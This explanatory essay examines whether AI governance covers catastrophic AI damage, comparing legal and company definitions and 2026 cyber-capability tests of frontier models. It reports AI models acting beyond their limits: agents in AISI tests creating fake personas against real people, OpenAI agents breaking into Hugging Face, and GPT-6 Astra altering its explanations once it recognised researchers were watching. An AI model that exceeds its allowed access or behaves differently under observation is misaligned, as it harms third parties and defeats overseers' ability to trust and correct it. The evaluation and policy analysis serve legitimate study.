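# Is the need to restrain increasingly capable AI from catastrophic damage a meaningful gap in governance?

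## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about it in 2026 concerns the claim that AI systems are becoming able to do catastrophic damage and that nothing in present governance reliably restrains them. Politicians as well as researchers now talk this way. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, with the leading models advancing much faster than anyone had expected. Satariano and Kang's news article *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* describes a September meeting near Brussels where one senior figure outlined how Europe could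 profit from AI and others raised worries about its safety.

The claim raises three questions, and people who agree on one may disagree on another. The first is what damage counts as catastrophic. Laws, companies and researchers set the threshold at different numbers of deaths or sums of money. The second is whether weak oversight becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, where oversight means the ways in which people notice, stop and correct what an AI system does. The third is whether existing rules leave a governance gap, which exists if no rule in force covers the danger, or if a rule covers it but isn't backed by the authority, information or capacity needed to reduce it.

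Whether AI could cause catastrophic damage and whether existing rules leave a gap are separate questions. Someone can believe that AI systems will soon be able to cripple a hospital network and still hold that ordinary computer-crime law deals with it, or see many gaps in the rules and doubt that anything they fail to cover would be a catastrophe.

### Frontier models and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, which a developer tunes by training rather than by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because that standard changes over time, California's law on such models, SB 53, sets a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations in training. In December 2026 the frontier includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, introduced in *Introducing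 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic released on 9 November.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent tries something, reads the result and tries again, often with nobody watching each step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a mid-priced model that plans, uses browsers and terminals, and runs on its own at a level that had required larger, more expensive models a few months earlier. Agents also work in groups. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours with little human intervention.

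### How developers train, test and release a model

The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. Most of the model's command of language comes from this stage. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explains as trial and error: the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for completing them. This can cause trouble because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, which may include getting around a restriction. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line, so the developer finds out what the model will do largely by testing it.

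Anthropic publishes its test results in documents called system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the ability to do AI research, and the model's tendency to misbehave, among other things. Outside bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, examines leading models, often before launch. All such tests are reliable only if a model behaves the same way under examination as it would elsewhere, which is not a safe assumption. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, when OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise that researchers were watching and altered its written explanations to suit the study.

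To see whether an agent can carry out an attack, testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own machines and data and, ideally, no way out. Sandboxes vary in how isolated they are. AISI gave agents internet access in one set of hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, well outside their task. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* reports that they created fake online personas to do so. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of runs as they happen, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests.

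Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a request from leading to a harmful result. A developer can train the model to refuse, add classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges), watch accounts for suspicious use, and restrict who gets access. Users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past these measures. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. Classifiers can also block harmless uses. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes happen, because it wanted a wider margin of safety.

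Release often happens in stages. A developer usually starts by using the model in its own training, testing or research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an evaluation before even this internal use. Public access may then come in tiers. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while only vetted individuals and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser limits. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI first offered its specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers because it feared the model could be misused.

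Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify these open-weight models, so restrictions on accounts no longer help. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and they are already useful to attackers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

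This is why some tests run with the safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could, and it might still do so after a jailbreak or for a customer with looser limits. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it applies in production, and measured its skill at covert influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Such results are evidence about the model's ability, but it is easy to misquote them as evidence about what a member of the public can get out of the released product.

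### What the leading models can do in late 2026

The newest evidence is of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time on the same network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had no human defenders and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their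 own. In NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he wrote that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

This evidence includes three terms from computer security. A zero-day is a security flaw unknown to those who could repair it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that many victims install in order to reach them all. Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than machines, to obtain access, information or money. The fake personas in AISI's tests are an example.

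Zero-days matter particularly because OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, is based on them. A model with this rating can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both have the rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Both are sold to ordinary subscribers, with safeguards.

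### Misuse, misalignment and accident

One way a model can contribute to harm is through misuse, in which a person deliberately uses it to cause damage. This requires only that the model be capable enough and comply. The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind.

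Harm can also come from a model that acts outside its instructions, which researchers call misalignment. In these cases, the person in charge makes a legitimate request and the agent does something else while carrying it out. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Insider reports that in an OpenAI test modelled on that break-in, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in under 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for the previous version. OpenAI worries that a model may detect such a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", but raised its estimate to "low" after the summer's incidents.

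The category does not depend on any view about machine minds. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* may well be right that there is little evidence of agents acting of their own volition, but an agent that enters a stranger's server without instructions causes the same harm whether or not we call that volition.

An accident involves neither a malicious user nor a model exceeding its instructions. Someone connects a test machine to the wrong network, or a system fails under load. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, notes a week in November with a rise in cyber incidents that officials or companies mostly put down to AI traffic overloading a system or to a hurried security repair crashing it. (He plainly doubts some of those assurances.)

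Real cases are hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed rogue agents, whereas Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that ran the tests. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that both explanations were plausible and that the public could not fully verify either. Classification still matters for policy, because vetting customers helps a good deal against misuse but hardly at all against an agent that escapes from a developer's own laboratory.

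### General law, AI law and company commitments

General law, which applies whether or not AI is involved, includes the criminal law on breaking into computers, liability for carelessness, and powers that governments hold for other purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart regard improvising with laws written for other purposes as a growing debt.

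AI-specific law places duties on people because they build or use AI. The legal publisher Mondaq considers the European Union's AI Act the most comprehensive example. In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would create national requirements, including ways to shut down a dangerous system, but that none has become law.

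Company commitments are promises that a developer makes about its own conduct. They include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company carries out the risk assessments in its system cards. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, also counts despite its official setting, because it is voluntary. Companies can decline voluntary measures. Anthropic, for example, chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model. The line between company commitments and law is not always sharp, since SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks that they write themselves.

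### The main camps

The heads of the largest American laboratories mostly support rules for frontier models. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement and let outside evaluators check its promises. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. A British parliamentary committee wants a broader law that covers AI across its whole life cycle, with an independent oversight body. Ramzanali and Lenhart also find frontier-only rules incomplete, and want Congress to create an expert agency for the wider technology market. The United Nations is urging countries to work towards a common framework.

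Others would go further than slowing down. In *AI #197*, Zvi thinks it would be close to insane to keep trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when nobody has a good plan even for a version that does what people want.

On the opposite side, President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and puts beating China first, and his administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Writers in Breakthrough Journal accept that criminals and governments can do great damage with AI, but expect the useful remedies to be more familiar and less sweeping than either the alarmed or their critics suppose. Others question the motives of the AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects that laboratories lobbying for rules want to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks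 many of the safety worries are sincere, but points out that these companies also have reason to fear cheaper open-weight rivals.

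## What counts as catastrophic damage

These camps may disagree partly about how much damage counts as catastrophic. California's law sets the threshold at $1 billion, while the framework OpenAI uses to decide how to handle its own models sets it at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack costing $5 billion would far exceed California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's, so a claim that governance fails to prevent "catastrophic" damage means little without a definition of the term.

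### The definitions side by side

California, New York and Illinois now share one definition of "catastrophic risk". California wrote it into SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York then replaced its own earlier term with California's when it amended the RAISE Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's wording almost exactly. All three laws draw partly on SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.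 SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and set its monetary threshold at $500 million.

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without any number of deaths or euros. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers. This breadth fits the act's stated purpose, which includes protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment, according to the text of Article 1 archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. The act uses numbers only to help regulators decide which models to cover. It presumes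 that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the regulator can also consider other measures, such as whether the model has 10,000 registered business users.

The companies' frameworks, which they revise over time, set much higher thresholds when they give numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes capability levels at which a model could cause additional harm "at severe scale", but gives no figure for that phrase.

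Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole use an even higher threshold. In the introduction to their 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They deliberately did not set an exact threshold between those figures.

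| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | One event or a total | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Single incident | AI use materially contributes, through one of three listed kinds of conduct |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As California |
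| Illinois SB 315, "catastrophic risk" (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As California |
| California SB 1047, "critical harm" (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Includes a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Model causes or materially enables the harm |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | No single-event test | Risk specific to high-impact capabilities |
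| OpenAI, "severe harm" (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Tracks harm that is sudden or beyond remedy | Tracks harm not achievable without frontier AI |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risks" (2023) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Not specified | Model directly causes harm that would not otherwise occur |
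| Google DeepMind, harm "at severe scale" (September 2025) | No number | No number | Not specified | Model reaches a listed capability level |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, "global catastrophe" (2008) | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | Not specified | None, since any cause counts |

### How SB 53's definition works

SB 53 is already in force, and two other states have copied it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful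 human oversight, or evades control.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet the criteria for both the size of the harm and the kind of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the criteria as if meeting any one were enough, which would make every evasion of control a catastrophic risk, however little harm followed.

The law defines a risk, so it can apply before anyone has died. A developer has to consider what harm its model could foreseeably contribute to, even before release, because the definition covers "development, storage, use". The words "foreseeable" and "material" exclude remote, speculative risks, but they leave much to the judgment of the company making the assessment.

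Meeting either threshold is enough, so a billion-dollar loss that hurts nobody qualifies, and so do 51 serious injuries with little financial loss. New York's original act set the human threshold at 100 people, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, so copying California made the law stricter on that point. None of the three states gives an economic justification for the $1 billion figure in the text of its law. California's Department of Technology must review the law's scope every year, but only to advise on which models and developers it should cover, not on the damage thresholds. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their state's law in their periodic reports.

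The term "single incident" is undefined, and incidents could be counted by attacker, cause, day or victim. Insurers have long fought over the same problem. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and the insurers disputed whether two aircraft made one insured occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004, separate juries reached different answers for insurers with different policy wordings. SB 1047 partly avoided the difficulty by including a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

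SB 53 also limits which kinds of loss count. It includes tangible and intangible property, which plausibly covers data and software as well as machines and money, but it excludes any fall in the value of shares or other equity. Without that exclusion, a modest breach at a very large company could count as a catastrophe because the company's share price fell. The definition also leaves out many harms that people associate with AI. The law firm Goodwin points out that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy.

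A developer's model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its only or main cause. Other drafts required a stronger causal link. An early version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The original RAISE Act required that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, that those activities be a substantial factor in it, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Anthropic's 2023 wording was stricter still, covering only devastation that would not have happened without the model. Almost no real attack would clearly meet that test, because a determined attacker usually has another route, even if it is slower.

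SB 53 is looser on this point, but its exclusions restore some of the strictness. Information from a model doesn't count if the public can find it in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to excuse an answer, but not a rival's chatbot. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which may include much military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

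The definition also excludes smaller models, because it applies only to a "frontier model". If a model trained with less than 10^26 operations helps kill a thousand people, that risk does not count as a "catastrophic risk" in the safety framework its developer has to publish. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 on this ground, warning that small specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 has the same limitation, though according to its opening findings, models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger from a smaller model that the company's published framework need not address.

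### The three kinds of conduct

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, explains why these three abilities are listed. A state working group had advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. According to the analysis, each of the listed abilities used to require expert knowledge. A search engine can point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull those facts together and guide the person through making one.

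Expert-level help with weapons covers help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model only has to advise, so a human can be in charge throughout, but the advice has to be at an expert's level, whoever receives it. Anthropic's judgment of Claude Mythos 5.1's help with known biological weapons seems very close to this description, although whether the resulting risk is "material" also depends on the safeguards around the model.

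The wording on cyberattacks and crimes is more restrictive. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Imagining a human in the model's place spares a court from deciding whether software can have a guilty mind, but the listed crimes still depend on a state of mind. If an unsupervised medical agent carelessly ordered the wrong dose for sixty patients and they died, a human who did the same would more likely be charged with manslaughter than murder, and the list includes neither manslaughter nor arson. SB 1047 had used a broader category of conduct that would be criminal if a human engaged in it. Inside Global Tech notes that it also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, a catch-all that SB 53 lacks.

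To count as evading control, a model only has to escape the control of its developer or its user. It doesn't have to commit a crime or be unsupervised, so an agent that ignores a customer's instruction to stop would qualify if the harm were large enough. The law doesn't define evasion, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably fit the wording because they went outside the limits of their test. The reported harm was far below $1 billion or 50 casualties, but a developer deciding whether such a risk exists should consider what a similar escape could do next time.

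### Four hard cases

If AI agents posed as executives or relatives in ten thousand frauds and took $200,000 from each victim, the losses would total $2 billion. Money is property, theft by false pretense is on SB 53's list of crimes, and the agents worked without supervision. The frauds still probably wouldn't count as catastrophic, because no single incident exceeds $200,000. A lawyer could argue that they were all one incident if one operator launched one system that ran the same script against everybody over a weekend, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes. That argument would be much weaker if many gangs committed the frauds over a year, even though the victims would lose the same amount.

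A flaw in shared software is a better candidate. If it costs 20,000 firms $60,000 each, the total is $1.2 billion, and the losses share a cause and a date, so it is natural to call them one incident. It is harder to say whether the model's role qualifies. An agent that finds the flaw and attacks all 20,000 firms by itself has carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. But if an AI coding tool wrote the flaw by mistake and human criminals found it, the model gave no help with a weapon, attacked nobody and evaded no one's control. The same is true if the faulty code crashes every machine without an attacker. SB 53 has no category for a catastrophic accident caused by a model doing its job badly. The type of loss matters too. If $10,000 of each firm's loss doesn't count as property, the total drops to exactly $1 billion, and the law requires more than that.

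The definition's strangest result is that, read literally, it seems to exclude a $10 billion attack in which a criminal directs a model, choosing the targets and approving each step, because the model acted with meaningful human oversight. The weapons provision doesn't cover the attack, since malware is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nor has the model evaded its user's control, since it did what he asked. Even if the model was jailbroken, it was the user who evaded the developer's control, and if the developer has published the weights, there may be no control left to evade.

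SB 53 is more naturally read as leaving out attacks that a human closely supervises. The legislature wrote a weapons provision that plainly includes human misuse, but required the absence of human oversight in the neighbouring one. SB 1047 had no such requirement when it covered a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. A court might still read SB 53 more broadly, because its findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" and refer to AI-enabled hacking. It might also decide that "oversight" means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, which would exclude a criminal. If the narrower reading is right, an attack is less likely to count when the criminal manages the model more carefully. The attack would still be a crime under ordinary law, but a developer could leave it out of its catastrophic risk assessment.

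It is unclear whether an outage that halts business but destroys no data causes a loss of property. A firm locked out of its systems has lost the use of something it owns, which one might call a temporary loss of intangible property. Lost income is harder to classify as a loss of property. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses that had lost trade because of a leak, without injury or damage to their property, could not sue the gas company for negligence. That decision concerned liability and doesn't control the meaning of SB 53, but it shows how sharply California law can distinguish lost income from damaged property. One passage in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis describes the threshold as "damage to rights in money or property", which would cover financial harm more easily, but the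 enacted wording is narrower. The threshold therefore probably includes the cost of repairing or replacing machines but excludes most lost sales. OpenAI's term, "economic damage", would cover both.

### What past cyber disasters cost

None of the three large disasters below depended on a frontier model, but they show what the thresholds would mean in practice.

NotPetya was malware that Russia's military released in June 2017 through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread across the world within hours and made infected machines unusable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The damage was roughly ten times California's dollar threshold, and on almost any reading a large part of it was damage to property. The total was about the amount that Bostrom and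 Ćirković considered too small for a global catastrophe, and many times smaller than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Those losses came largely from interrupted business. Even if a frontier model had written the update, SB 53's definition would not have covered the outage unless the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control.

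A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped the British carmaker's production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (around $2.5 billion), spread across more than 5,000 organisations. That estimate consists largely of lost output by the company and its suppliers. If only property damage counted, the total might well fall under $1 billion.

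These estimates use different methods and cover different groups of victims, so the comparison is rough. All three headline figures are above $1 billion, but "hundreds of billions" means at least about $200 billion, which is more than ten times the largest of them.

### Is the threshold too low, or does it miss the point?

One complaint, with some support from the figures, is that a $1 billion threshold is low enough to include ordinary cyber losses. Besides the three events above, the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American firm that processes medical payments, cost its parent company about $3 billion. Outside computing, the US government's weather agency counted 27 weather and climate disasters of at least $1 billion in the United States in 2024, and few people would call all of them catastrophic in the sense that worries AI researchers.

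SB 53's definition also has requirements besides the money threshold. A repeat of NotPetya with AI assistance might fall outside it because officers supervised the model, and a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage would fall outside it because nobody attacked anything. The definition is considerably narrower than its billion-dollar figure suggests, in some places for reasons that have little to do with how much damage is done.

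How low a threshold should be also depends on what happens when a risk crosses it. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish, assess and report. A threshold of $1 billion seems reasonable for duties of that kind, since including a few events that are very bad but not catastrophic only adds some paperwork. It would be harder to defend as the threshold for a government ban on a model. OpenAI uses its much higher figure to help determine which dangers get its most demanding safeguards, and a company might reasonably reserve those for the worst cases. The public might still want to hear about a $5 billion danger that falls below the company's definition of severe.

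The opposite complaint, that every threshold ignores near misses and slowly accumulating harm, is only partly right about near misses. An agent that breaks into a hospital network and stops before doing damage has caused no deaths or losses, so the incident isn't a catastrophe under any of these definitions. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, and a near miss is some of the best evidence of risk available. A developer that has watched its agents break out of a test once can hardly call the next breakout unforeseeable. That evidence still has to reach someone outside the company, though, and SB 53's separate definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" mostly requires actual harm.

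Slow accumulation is a more serious problem for the American definitions. Fifty incidents that each kill twenty people would leave a thousand dead without any of them passing SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's framework deliberately excludes much slowly accumulating harm, because it tracks only harms that are felt at once or that nobody could feasibly remedy. A decent reason for such limits is that any tool with hundreds of millions of users will eventually contribute to a billion dollars of fraud, as email and telephones do, so a definition that summed all losses would soon classify every such tool as catastrophic. It would also require working out how much of each small loss the model caused.

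The EU's definition can include accumulating harm because it is based on effects on society and whether they can spread, and doesn't require a single incident. But this makes the threshold uncertain. A developer reading SB 53 can at least calculate whether a scenario passes $1 billion, while one reading the AI Act has to decide what counts as a "significant" impact, and has an interest in the answer. A compromise would keep the dollar figure but add together harms from one model, using one method, within a limited period, much as SB 1047 did for a series of attacks on infrastructure. That would include the ten thousand frauds if one system committed them in a month, but exclude the background level of crime that people commit with every popular technology.

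## How code, security flaws and impersonation could lead to catastrophic damage

The NotPetya cyberattack did more than $10 billion of damage without AI, but it took a state's military hackers to carry it out. AI could make such attacks more common by doing the skilled work for people who can't do it themselves, or by doing it without being asked. The abilities that matter most are using security flaws, writing software and passing as a person. AISI and the developers measured all three in 2026, though mostly in simulations, which lack many of a real organisation's defences.

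### From a security flaw to damage

To do harm with a security flaw, an attacker has to find it, build a working attack on it (an exploit) and get that attack onto a machine in use. This usually gives them access to one unimportant computer. To steal, lock or destroy much, they then have to extend their access across the network until they reach something valuable, such as the accounts that administer every other machine. They have to do all this before the defenders notice the intrusion or repair the flaw. An attack can fail at any of these stages, so a model that is very good at finding flaws can't necessarily cripple a company.

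AISI tests individual skills with short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. Within weeks of the Mythos result, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

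Real attacks require many such skills in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI has since tested newer models and built harder networks.

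| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company, 32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
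| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones covers only the middle of an attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had given it network access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

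AISI also tracks how fast these skills are improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short exercises, and uses this to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that it has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from a previous estimate of eight months. The new rate would mean nearly a sixfold increase every year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the size of the gap is hard to measure because they succeeded on almost all of the longest exercises, and only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what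 an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models broke into, was meant to be much harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier networks.

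The setup error limits what this result shows about the early stages of an attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as explaining that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", roughly where an attacker would be after getting in, though without any passwords. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real employees. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His point seems more important for a hospital or a town council, which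 attackers can choose because its security is weak.

OpenAI had already found something similar in its own tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI later concluded that the model had. It reports that Astra broke out of a web browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Fortune (2026) reported that in a separate test with 20 serious flaws, the model also found and used two zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

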